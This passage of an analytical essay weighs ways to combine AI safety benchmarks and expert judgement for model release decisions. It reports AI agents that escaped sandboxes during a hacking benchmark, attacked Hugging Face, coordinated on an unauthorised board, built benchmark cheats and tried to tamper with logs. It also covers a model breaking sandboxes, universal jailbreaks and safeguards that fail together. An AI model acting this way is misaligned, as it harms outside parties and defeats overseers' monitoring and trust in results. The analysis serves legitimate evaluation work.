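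These problems disappear when the rankings have enough structure, for example when the models can be placed in a line so that, on each measure, one model is best and results get steadily worse on either side of it. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and 1,426 met this condition in every subject. If a developer's safety indicators all ranked models in nearly the same order, cycles and reversals would rarely be a problem, but a single indicator would then do almost as well as the whole set.

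Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages of scores, because averages use the size of the gaps between models as well as their order. Zhang and Hardt looked for a similar weakness in averages. They calculated what would happen if some of a test's correct answers were replaced with random ones. This narrows the gaps between models without changing their order on that test, so it has much the same effect as lowering the test's weight. They then searched for the combination of these replacements across tests that would change the overall ranking most.

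Across seven benchmarks that average scores, rankings were more fragile when the tests disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.96. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixes maths, science and common-sense questions, noise could reverse the order of 54% of model pairs, compared with only 11% on GLUE, whose language tasks are much more alike. Both figures are worst cases that allow noise to wipe out nearly all the information in some tests. Across 11 benchmarks that use win rates, the correlation was weaker, at 0.61.

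Varied evidence adds the most information to a safety index, but it is also the most likely to conflict. When it does, the ranking depends more on the weights.

The formula also affects what a developer gains by training on the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) models a developer that picks certain tests to train on, at a cost that does not depend on how far its model climbs. If the index uses only rankings, and moving up on one test never lowers the overall position, no strategy beats aiming for first place on every test the developer picks. If the index is instead the lowest of the scores, the developer would gain nothing by training on any test except the one where its model scores worst.

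### Estimating one underlying ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index treats benchmark scores as evidence about one underlying ability. It measures capability, not safety, although it has also played a part in a release decision. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, wanted to compare models that had not all taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They predict the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

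score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b · (*C*_m − *D*_b)).

*C*_m is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0. They also set its slope to 1 to fix the size of the units, which would otherwise be arbitrary. On this scale, GPT-4's capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. Epoch AI converts these numbers to a different scale for publication. According to *Frontier Lag*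 (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, that scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The curve accounts for saturation. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. For a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 0, it predicts 99.2% and nearly 100%, so the scores barely reflect a large difference in capability. The method adjusts each benchmark's weight automatically. If *p* is the predicted score, a benchmark's influence on the estimate for a model is proportional to α_b · *p* · (1 − *p*). For the same slope, a benchmark on which a model scores 50% has about 25 times the influence of one on which it scores 99%.

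The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. They defend this assumption as the simplest approach and show that it works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explains 71% of the variation on average. The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark but worse on one that includes images, where Gemini models did better than predicted.

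An uneven profile like this counts as prediction error in the Epoch model, and the index does not show it. That is acceptable for tracking progress in general capability. But a safety index built the same way would give model A a middling score. Its 15 on biological weapons would count as one badly predicted result, and high scores elsewhere would compensate for it, as in an average.

*Frontier Lag* reports that when a model has several scores on the same benchmark, for instance at different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI uses the highest in the index. This makes sense for capability, where any one result is a lower bound. A safety index should instead use the lowest refusal score, since an attacker looks for the setting in which the model refuses least.

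Researchers fit related formulas to safety tests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page reports one for a benchmark that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The formula gives each of 81 models one ability score and each of 450 prompts one difficulty score. It assigned a correct response a higher probability than an incorrect one about 90% of the time on results held back from the fitting. Much of this success could come from some prompts being harder than others. A single ability score is also awkward here, because a model that refuses too much could get the same score as one that refuses too little.

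### Refusing and complying: the Artificial Analysis index

An index that counted only refusals would give its highest score to a model that refused everything. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tries to avoid this in the Safety Index it launched in December 2026. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index draws on five evaluations and includes harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones. According to Scale Labs, FORTRESS, a source for one of the five, pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one. The score is a mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

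Helpfulness can therefore compensate for harm to some extent. If, for illustration, refusals of harmful requests had a weight of two-thirds in an arithmetic mean, a model that refused everything would score 67. A model that answered every harmless request and half of the harmful ones would also score 67, although it would be far more dangerous. With a geometric mean and the same weights, the more dangerous model would score 63 and the other 0. A company choosing a chatbot may well want to balance safety against usefulness. But answering harmless questions doesn't make it less dangerous to answer harmful ones, so a developer deciding whether to release a model should look at the refusal rate for harmful requests separately.

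Artificial Analysis deliberately began with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response is a matter of judgement, and privacy because so much depends on context. Later versions are to cover malicious use of tools, model theft and deception. The launch article mentions recent incidents in which models pursued a goal so persistently that they did harm. A model can do this without receiving a harmful request, so a test of refusals would be unlikely to detect it.

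The ranking also compares deployed systems with bare models. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. It does this to imitate what a motivated attacker would face. That seems fair, but a proprietary model's lead may come from its filters.

### Grades relative to other systems: AILuminate

MLCommons, an industry body that develops AI benchmarks, publishes grades for chatbots. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, explain how the first full version works. It sends a system prompts from 12 categories of hazard, and other AI models judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. The system's score is the percentage of answers that do. Dividing this by the score of a reference system gives a ratio, which determines most of the grades:

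| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% unsafe answers |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons sets the reference rate by taking the two best-scoring systems with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and using the worse score. Comparing every system with the same reference leaves their order unchanged, which avoids the reversals that affect win rates. But when the reference improves, a system's grade can fall even though its behaviour hasn't changed. "Good" means roughly as safe as a good small open model, which may not be safe enough. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* page lists relative grading among the benchmark's limitations.

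The overall grade pools the answers from all 12 categories, so a low rate of unsafe answers in one category fully compensates for a high rate in another. Suppose each category has the same number of prompts and a reference rate of 2%. A system that gives unsafe answers to 12% of prompts about indiscriminate weapons, and to no other prompts, has an overall rate of 1%. That is half the reference rate, so its overall grade is Very Good. Its grade for indiscriminate weapons is Poor, because its rate in that category is six times the reference rate.

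AILuminate also includes grades for each hazard, so a careful reader would find the problem. But Ghosh and colleagues say the single grade is meant for non-technical users deciding questions such as whether to release or buy a system, and these users are the least likely to look further. Error in the automatic judging can also be large enough that a system's plausible range spans several grades. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that an expert attacker who adapted to a particular model would get a much higher rate of unsafe answers.

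### Safety and inverse capability: the EU dashboard

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and groups the results by these risks. The researchers rephrased each item in several ways and also placed it in a realistic scenario, partly because a model might have seen the original during training. Dashboard users can change how the results are combined.

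One option is to replace the average over all versions of an item with the worst result for that item. This lowers the models' scores by 15 to 37 points. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Flash all average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 36, 50 and 49. Llama's average did not show how easily a change of wording could defeat its refusals.

Some of the drop would occur even if the wording made no difference. If a model had an independent 90% chance of refusing each of five versions of a request, it would refuse all five only 59% of the time. An attacker can keep trying, though, so the worst case is more relevant to misuse. But the dashboard averages these worst results across items, so a model can still offset complete failure on a few very dangerous requests with good results on the rest.

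The published scores also contain implicit weights, because the overall score is the plain average of the four risk scores. The loss of control score comes from a single set of multiple-choice questions testing for power-seeking and self-preservation, so that set counts for a quarter of the total. The harmful manipulation score is the average of 11 measures, so each counts for one forty-fourth. One of those 11 covers the role models that an AI names for a given nationality.

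Leaving out indicators also has a large effect. Emmerson and colleagues report some results only as diagnostics and exclude them from the scores. One of these is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, on which a high score means dangerous knowledge. In the worst-case view, Anthropic's models score 85.7 (A−) for CBRN weapons, based on two benchmarks that measure refusals. Their score on the excluded benchmark, reversed so that higher means safer, is 8.1. Giving it equal weight with the other two would lower the average to 59.8 (C+).

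Emmerson and colleagues also exclude a test of whether models wrongly refuse legitimate security questions from the cyber score. The dashboard still shows the result, because a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe on cyber offence. The order of the developers on this test is almost the reverse of their order on safety, with Anthropic lowest at 54.6 and Mistral highest at 98.8. If the test counted equally with the other cyber tests, Mistral's cyber score would rise from 10.2 to 32.4. Artificial Analysis includes this kind of result in its index, so the index and the dashboard can rate a cautious model differently even when both record the same rate of refusing harmful requests.

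A slider lets users decide how much a model's general capability should count against it. If *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's score on Artificial Analysis's index of general capability and *w* is the weight on capability, the result is the geometric mean

score(*w*) = *s*^(1 − *w*) · (100 − *c*)^*w*.

The score depends only on behaviour when *w* is 0 and only on capability when *w* is 1. In between, low capability can partly compensate for bad behaviour. When *w* is 0.5, a model with *s* = 80 and *c* = 50 scores 63, while a less capable and much worse-behaved model with *s* = 45 and *c* = 10 scores 64.

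Some compensation of this kind is reasonable, but a geometric mean limits it in the wrong way. It suits cases in which a model is safe only if every indicator is good. Serious misuse requires a model that is capable and also complies with the request, so a good result on either indicator can be enough. For example, the geometric mean gives 22 to a weak model that complies with almost any request (*s* = 5, *c* = 5) and 49 to a stronger model with *s* = 60 and *c* = 60, which makes the weak model look far more dangerous.

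Multiplying the dangers instead of the safety scores reverses this. If 100 − *s* is roughly how often a model goes along with harm, the weak model's danger is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, and the stronger model's is 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.24. This formula also has a weakness, because it assigns zero danger to any model that behaves perfectly in the tests, however capable it is. A developer that doubts whether good behaviour would survive a determined attack has reason to count capability against the model anyway.

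## The case for judging the evidence as a whole

Multiplying a model's capability by how often it complies with harmful requests gives a sensible estimate of danger only if the two are unrelated across tasks. Supporters of holistic judgement use problems like this to argue that separate scores lose information needed to judge a model's safety, and that no formula can recover it.

### Danger in combination

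Suppose testers give two models the same 100 hazardous tasks. They first switch off each model's refusals and count how many tasks it can do. Then they switch the refusals back on and count how many requests it complies with.

| Model | Tasks it can do | Requests it complies with | Capability × compliance | Tasks it can do and complies with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1–50 | 1–50 | 25% | 50% |
| E | 1–50 | 51–100 | 25% | 0% |

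Both models score 50% on capability and 50% on compliance, but model D will carry out half of the hazardous tasks for anyone who asks, and model E will carry out none.

In general, if a model can do a share *a* of the tasks and complies with a share *c* of the requests, the share of tasks on which it does both lies between

max(0, *a* + *c* − 1) and min(*a*, *c*).

When both shares are 50%, this range runs from 0% to 50%. If the model complied with only 2% of requests, the range would be 0% to 2%, and the separate scores would be nearly sufficient, unless those few requests included the worst ones. The objection is therefore most serious for models with mid-range scores.

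Real models could plausibly resemble either D or E. A model that refuses crude requests for help with a poisoning may still answer technical questions whose purpose it doesn't recognise, and those may be the questions it answers best. A developer that trains its model to refuse exactly the tasks it is good at will push it towards E.

Testers can fix the problem in this example without any holistic judgement. They lost the information by averaging each list separately, and a program can count the overlap as well as an expert can. The comparison does require access to two versions of the model. AISI asks developers for a version trained only to be helpful, as well as the version the public will get.

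A model can match another on single hacking skills but fall behind it in a long attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports tests of GLM-5.2, a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The testers also ran it in a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as the older Opus 4.5.

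Two models with similar scores on the separate skills were not equally good at the simulated network attack. AISI treats the attack results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

Small differences in a model's success rate on single steps can greatly change its chance of completing a whole attack. If a model succeeds at each step of a 32-step attack 90% of the time and can't retry, it completes the attack about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the attack 52% of the time.

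Here too, testers can measure the combination directly by running the whole attack, but not for the worst dangers, because nobody can safely test whether a model helps someone carry out a biological attack from start to finish. AISI uses harmless proxies for parts of the task and checks with specialists that these are appropriate. Someone then has to judge how the parts would fit together, because separate scores for the parts don't measure that.

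### Safeguards that fail together

A similar problem arises when a developer uses several safeguards at once. Suppose an attack must get past refusal training, a filter on requests and a filter on answers, and each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through. The three scores are the same in both cases, but a hundred times as many attacks get through in the second.

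The overlap need not be large to matter. Suppose that 5% of the attacks use a disguise, such as a rare language, that defeats all three safeguards every time. To miss 10% overall, each safeguard must then miss about 5.3% of the other attacks. If it misses those independently, the share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5%,

which is fifty times the figure for full independence. An attacker who discovers the disguise will also use it every time, and every attack will then succeed.

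Failures can also be shared across requests, because a universal jailbreak works for many different harmful ones. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026), two models, Grok 4.5 from xAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, had hundreds of these jailbreaks when the nonprofit FAR.AI tested them. If a model refuses 990 out of 1,000 harmful requests, a single universal jailbreak could still make it comply with most of those 990, so the refusals are not 990 separate pieces of evidence that the model is safe.

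The developer can attack all three safeguards together and count how many attacks succeed. However, by a standard rule of thumb, testers need about 3,000 attacks with no successes to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.1%. Those attacks must also resemble the ones that real attackers will use, which the testers can only guess.

Knowing how the safeguards work is therefore valuable. An engineer may know that both filters are versions of the same small model, trained on the same examples, and expect them to fail together. A formula that uses only the three miss rates leaves this out. This is one of the better arguments for expert judgement, because the engineer's reason is specific and colleagues can check it.

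### Evidence from outside the list

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can break into computer systems. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards to see its full ability. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments, but they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

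Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for the research organisation METR, working on OpenAI's premises. They describe a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

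A high score on ExploitGym would normally suggest that a model is good at hacking. In this case, the score would have been hard to interpret even as a measure of capability, because the agents could cheat. Their behaviour during the test was much more relevant to a safety judgement. They attacked a company outside the test and tried to conceal their cheating, and a formula based only on the ExploitGym score would have left out both.

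However, nobody needs to weigh the evidence delicately to see that an attack on an outside company matters. It is as clear an exception as Meehl's broken leg, and a developer could easily add a rule that any such attack blocks a release. Experts also can't take an attack into account unless they know about it. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, the company realised on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. Hugging Face had disclosed it four days earlier. Before 20 July, even the best panel at OpenAI would have been working from incomplete evidence.

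OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a less obvious case. The company had given some staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks, and paused that access when the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. For example, it broke out of sandboxes in pursuit of narrow goals. Some of its actions looked harmless one at a time, and a monitor that scored each action separately could have passed them all, but together they suggested that the model was not behaving as its developers intended.

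OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". It then built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. What people had noticed while using the model therefore became part of the next list of indicators. This supports giving experts time with a model and freedom to look for problems. It gives less support to letting them combine the results in their heads, because OpenAI could automate some of the checks once it knew what to look for.

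### The same score with different access

GLM-5.2 also shows why the same capability score can mean different things for different models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, agrees with AISI that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities are similar to those of Opus 4.6. But Anthropic can watch for misuse of Opus 4.6, ban users or withdraw the model, whereas Z.ai can take these steps only for people who use GLM-5.2 through its own service.

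The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the dual-use biology tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. If SaferAI had counted refusals as failures, Opus 4.7 would have scored poorly on hacking, but that score would have shown little about how well it could hack if someone got past its refusals.

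SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". Better refusals would have helped people who use GLM-5.2 through Z.ai, but would have done much less to stop a determined attacker. CAISI points out that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get round its safeguards, however robust these are against jailbreaks. Emmerson and colleagues give GLM-5.2 an average of 79.72 on their index of systemic risk and a worst-case score of 57.95. Both scores measure how the model behaves with its safeguards in place, and would have been the same if Z.ai had kept the weights private.

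Other circumstances also affect the verdict, and some favour open models. When Z.ai published GLM-5.2, defenders had already had about four months to prepare for models with similar hacking skills. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defences which stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. But open models can be cheap to misuse. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6.

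A fixed rule can handle the main point in one line: if the developer publishes the weights, assessors should ignore the safeguard scores and judge the model as though it had no safeguards. It's harder to write a rule for how much time defenders need, because that depends on who they are and what they have done with the time so far.

### What critics of separate scores propose

In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) describe how Google DeepMind tests its models. They object that current methods often examine a model in isolation, ignoring the people and institutions that affect whether harm occurs. A benchmark can record that a model made a false claim, but it cannot show whether users will believe the claim or whether some groups are more likely to believe it than others. They want experiments with users and studies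 of wider social effects alongside benchmarks and red-teaming.

Weidinger and colleagues use "holistic" to mean that one framework should cover many risks, methods and points of view, not that an expert should reach the verdict without a formula. In Sawyer's terms, they mostly discuss how to collect evidence, so someone could accept all their recommendations and still combine the results mechanically.

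AISI is closer to the holistic position when it warns against basing strong claims on automated tests alone. These tests do not mirror real use, their automatic marking can be wrong, and better prompting may reveal further abilities. AISI also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a model that scores low in one area may still give substantial help in another. It uses automated results mainly to indicate what red-teaming and studies with people are likely to find.

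But AISI also limits its own discretion. Before it starts testing a model, it writes down its methods, its scoring and the kind of headline claims it expects to make. This fits its longer-term plan to set threshold results in advance. AISI seems to rely on interpretation partly because the science is immature, which does not imply that interpretation will always be better.

Some critics go further and argue that even a perfect benchmark would leave its results unexplained. They borrow from the evaluation of social programmes, where evaluators commonly ask which outcomes occur, for whom, and under what conditions. In an uplift study, for example, they would compare the groups' results and also interview participants about how the model helped them. The interviews could reveal that a model helped only people who already knew which questions to ask. These critics also want to keep the existing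 tests and add to them, so their argument is again mostly about how to collect and interpret evidence.

### Writing the combinations into the rule

A supporter of fixed rules can accept most of the examples above and change the formula. The rule could count the tasks that a model can do and does not refuse, use the result of attacking all the safeguards together, and block any model that attacks outsiders. Risk models, which set out the steps from a capability to a harm, are a more systematic way to include such interactions. If experts can explain clearly why a combination is dangerous, they can probably write a rule for it.

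But they may be able to do so only after seeing the combination. Ten indicators form 45 pairs and 1,013 different groups of two or more. Most of these groups don't matter, and no expert would think through all of them either. An expert needs to consider only the combinations that turn up in the model under review, while whoever writes a fixed rule has to guess which ones will matter in models that don't exist yet.

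As with other overrides, this freedom is most valuable when a new model does things that earlier ones could not, such as working for days or coordinating with hundreds of copies of itself. Using it to block a release is also safer than using it to allow one. A developer could then add each newly discovered combination to the rule for the next model.

### Whether experts weigh patterns

The holistic case also assumes that experts take combinations of evidence into account. Psychologists tested this in the 1960s, when doctors commonly said that the meaning of one sign depended on which others were present. In *An Analysis-of-Variance Model for the Assessment of Configural Cue Utilization in Clinical Judgment* (1968), Paul Hoffman, Paul Slovic and Leonard Rorer gave nine doctors descriptions of stomach ulcers. Each description combined seven X-ray signs, and the doctors rated how likely the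 ulcer was to be malignant.

On average, a weighted sum of the separate signs accounted for roughly 90% of the consistent variation in a doctor's ratings. The largest interaction between signs accounted for only about 3% of the variation, even for the doctor who seemed to rely on patterns most. The doctors may have believed they were reading patterns, but their ratings were mostly what adding up the signs would have produced.

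If AI experts work the same way, a formula could do the adding more consistently. However, a weighted sum can closely match the ratings of someone who does not add at all. Imagine an expert who rates danger by multiplying capability *x* by compliance *y*, and who sees models spread evenly from 0 to 1 on both. The best-fitting sum is

*x*/2 + *y*/2 − 1/4.

The expert's ratings have a variance of 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144, and the sum has a variance of 6/144. The sum therefore accounts for six-sevenths of the variation, or 86%, although the expert relies entirely on the combination. The fit is worst at the extremes:

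| Capability | Compliance | Expert's rating | Best-fitting sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

A close fit across ordinary cases thus shows little about how experts handle the rare, extreme ones that matter most for a release. Still, the doctors in the ulcer study probably were mostly adding up the signs. The imaginary expert's interaction accounts for 14% of the variation, well above the 3% in that study, although any one interaction would tend to look smaller among seven signs than between two.

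Developers could test their own experts with four invented files of evidence. Two would describe a weak model and two a highly capable one, with the weights private in one file of each pair and published in the other. Publishing the weights should add little danger for the weak model and a lot for the highly capable one. If the experts raise their danger ratings by about the same amount for both models, a formula that multiplies capability by access to the weights would capture this interaction better than they do.

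## The case for structured judgement

Structured judgement takes something from each of the other two positions. Experts rate every factor before they discuss the overall verdict, then give written reasons for that verdict. Supporters hope this removes much of the noise in expert judgement while still letting experts act on a dangerous combination of factors that no rule anticipated.

### The mediating assessments protocol

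*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), by Kahneman, Sibony and Dan Lovallo, describes a general procedure of this kind, called the mediating assessments protocol. They designed it for business decisions, such as whether to buy a competitor. Even when a board studies such a decision carefully, its members form an overall impression early, change it slowly and interpret later evidence to fit it. A panel judging an AI model could do the same. Members who first hear that the model once tried to copy its own weights may distrust its excellent refusal rates, while members who see the refusal rates first may explain away the copying attempt.

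Applied to a release decision, the protocol would work roughly as follows:

1. The panel chooses a handful of factors in advance. These might be how much the model helps a novice make a biological weapon, how well it attacks computer networks, whether it acts against instructions, and how well its safeguards withstand a determined attacker.
2. A different team assesses each factor, using only the evidence on that factor. The team ends its chapter with a rating of how strongly this evidence favours or opposes release, leaving aside how important the factor is.
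3. The panel meets and takes the chapters in order. Members decide, first individually and then as a group, whether to accept or change each rating. Nobody comments on the release as a whole.
4. The chair displays all the ratings together. The panel then discusses the overall verdict and votes.

The panel should first assess any factors that could decide the outcome on their own. It can stop early if it finds a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud in an acquisition.

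*The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a chapter of *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, recommends rating each case by comparing it with others where possible. For example, a venture capital firm that adopted the protocol asks whether a founder's technical skills are comparable to those of named founders it already knows. A safety team could similarly rank a model's hacking ability against that of the last ten models it tested, which is clearer than calling it "strong".

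Kahneman had tried an early form of this in the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers' overall ratings of recruits predicted performance poorly, so he had them score six attributes separately, including punctuality and sociability. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old ratings. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

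The army interviewer's intuition was only one more score to combine with the rest, so the result is compatible with the research on overrides, in which clinicians who could change a formula's answer usually made it worse. A panel that votes freely at the end, by contrast, can ignore its ratings completely. The army result therefore supports delaying intuition, but it gives much weaker support for letting intuition determine the final decision.

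Lovallo and his co-authors nevertheless advise against giving the factors explicit weights. One reason is that executives reject weights, which concerns acceptance rather than accuracy. The other is that weights leave no room for interactions between factors, which is also the main argument for holistic judgement. They have not measured how well the protocol itself works. Members of the venture capital firm thought it saved time and had improved several investments, but its quantitative effects would take years to assess.

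*Assessing the Merits and Faults of Holistic and Disaggregated Judgments* (Hal Arkes, Claudia González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments on evaluating colleges and one on evaluating job applicants. Participants rated each option as a whole and also rated its characteristics one by one. In the college experiments, the combined separate ratings followed the colleges' actual characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did. The combined ratings also agreed better with participants' choices between pairs of colleges when there were 10 colleges to rate, but not when there were 60. Participants preferred to give overall ratings in all three experiments.

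These experiments tested whether people judged consistently, because there was no correct answer to which college was best. Arkes and colleagues also added up the separate ratings with a formula, so their results support only the first half of structured judgement. A supporter of fixed rules could equally cite them.

### Predicting violence

Forensic psychologists have compared structured judgement directly with formulas. They assess whether a patient or prisoner is likely to become violent, often before someone decides whether to release them. One of their most widely used tools is the HCR-20, which Christopher Webster and colleagues first published in 1995. It lists ten factors from the person's history (such as earlier violence), five about their current mental state and five about their future circumstances. The evaluator rates how far each factor is present, considers how the factors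 might lead this particular person to violence, and then gives an overall rating of low, moderate or high risk. The tool has no cut-off score, so one or two factors can justify a high rating.

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a purely statistical alternative, has 12 items. Its developers derived the items' weights from the records of about 600 men who had been in a maximum-security hospital in Ontario. Each range of total scores corresponds to a probability of violent reoffending.

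Researchers usually compare such tools by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later became violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Jay Singh, Martin Grann and Seena Fazel (2011) reviewed 68 studies and found a median AUC of 0.74 for the statistical guide and 0.70 for the HCR-20. Min Yang, Stephen Wong and Jeremy Coid (2010) compared nine tools, including these two, and concluded that all nine predicted violence about equally well.

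The gap was larger for sexual offenders. Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon (2009) pooled 118 studies and measured how far apart each method placed those who committed another sexual offence and those who did not. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations for statistical tools designed to predict sexual reoffending, 0.46 for structured judgement and 0.42 for unstructured judgement, so structure helped very little. Evaluators who adjusted the statistical scores using their own judgement made them less accurate.

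Even the near-tie for the HCR-20 gives structured judgement limited support, because many studies of the tool add up the 20 ratings as numbers, which tests an equally weighted formula rather than the evaluator's verdict. Kevin Douglas, James Ogloff and Stephen Hart (2003) did test the verdict, on 100 forensic patients, and found that it improved on the total score, although Douglas and Hart are also among the tool's developers.

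The strongest argument for the HCR-20 may be that evaluators can use it to recommend treatment or supervision as well as rate the risk. It covers current symptoms and future living arrangements as well as the past, whereas most items in the statistical guide are past facts that nobody can change. Evaluators making a structured judgement of an AI model could also recommend conditions, such as releasing it only to vetted customers until the company has improved its monitoring. A formula could support such conditions only if its designers had written them in beforehand.

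### Rating banks

US bank supervisors have used structured judgement since 1979. Mondaq's *FFIEC Proposes Comprehensive Revisions To The CAMELS Rating System* (2026) explains that examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on each of the six CAMELS components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They then give the bank an overall rating on the same scale.

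Under the rules, the overall rating is usually close to the component ratings but is not their average. Management also receives "special consideration". Suppose a bank gets a 4 for management and a 2 for everything else. The average is 2.3, but an examiner could give the bank a 3 because bad management may cause losses that have not yet appeared in its accounts.

That part of the system is now in dispute. In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which brings together the main US supervisors, proposed the first major revision in 30 years. The revision would remove the special consideration for management but keep the six components and the separate overall rating. A bank could generally get a 3 or worse for weak risk management only if the weakness resulted in "material financial risk", with exceptions for problems such as serious breaches of the law. Comments closed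 on 17 August, and the revision was still a proposal later that month.

*Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports objections from banks, credit unions and supervisors that "material financial risk", the proposal's key term, has no clear legal meaning. *Banking agencies propose major changes to how financial institutions are rated* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) describes another criticism, that examiners now look ahead, whereas financial damage is a lagging indicator. Jonathan Gould, who heads one of the supervising agencies, supports the direction of the changes but thinks they do too little about double counting. According to *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026), he complained that the management rating has often repeated problems already captured by other components.

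An AI panel would face both problems. If it rates "safeguards" and "the company's handling of misuse" separately, one weak filter could lower both ratings, and the panel might mistake this for two independent reasons to delay. The argument about lagging indicators applies more strongly to AI than to banks, because a supervisor who waits for losses can often still close a bank before its depositors lose money, while a panel that waits for evidence of catastrophic harm would act too late to prevent it.

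Bank supervisors can also learn from past ratings in a way that AI panels cannot. The council analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 before making its proposal, and many banks failed in that period.

### Grading medical trials

Medical researchers who combine results from several trials need to know which trials to trust. They used to score each trial on a checklist and add up the points. Peter Jüni, Anne Witschi and colleagues (1999), in *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis*, tested 25 of these checklists on the same 17 trials, which compared a newer form of the blood thinner heparin with the standard one for preventing blood clots after surgery.

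The answer depended on the scale. With six of the scales, the high-quality trials showed no significant advantage for the newer drug, while the low-quality trials did. With seven others, only the high-quality trials showed a significant advantage. With the remaining 12, effects were similar in both groups. So a reviewer could have reached either conclusion about the drug, depending on which scale they chose, even though all the scales were meant to measure quality.

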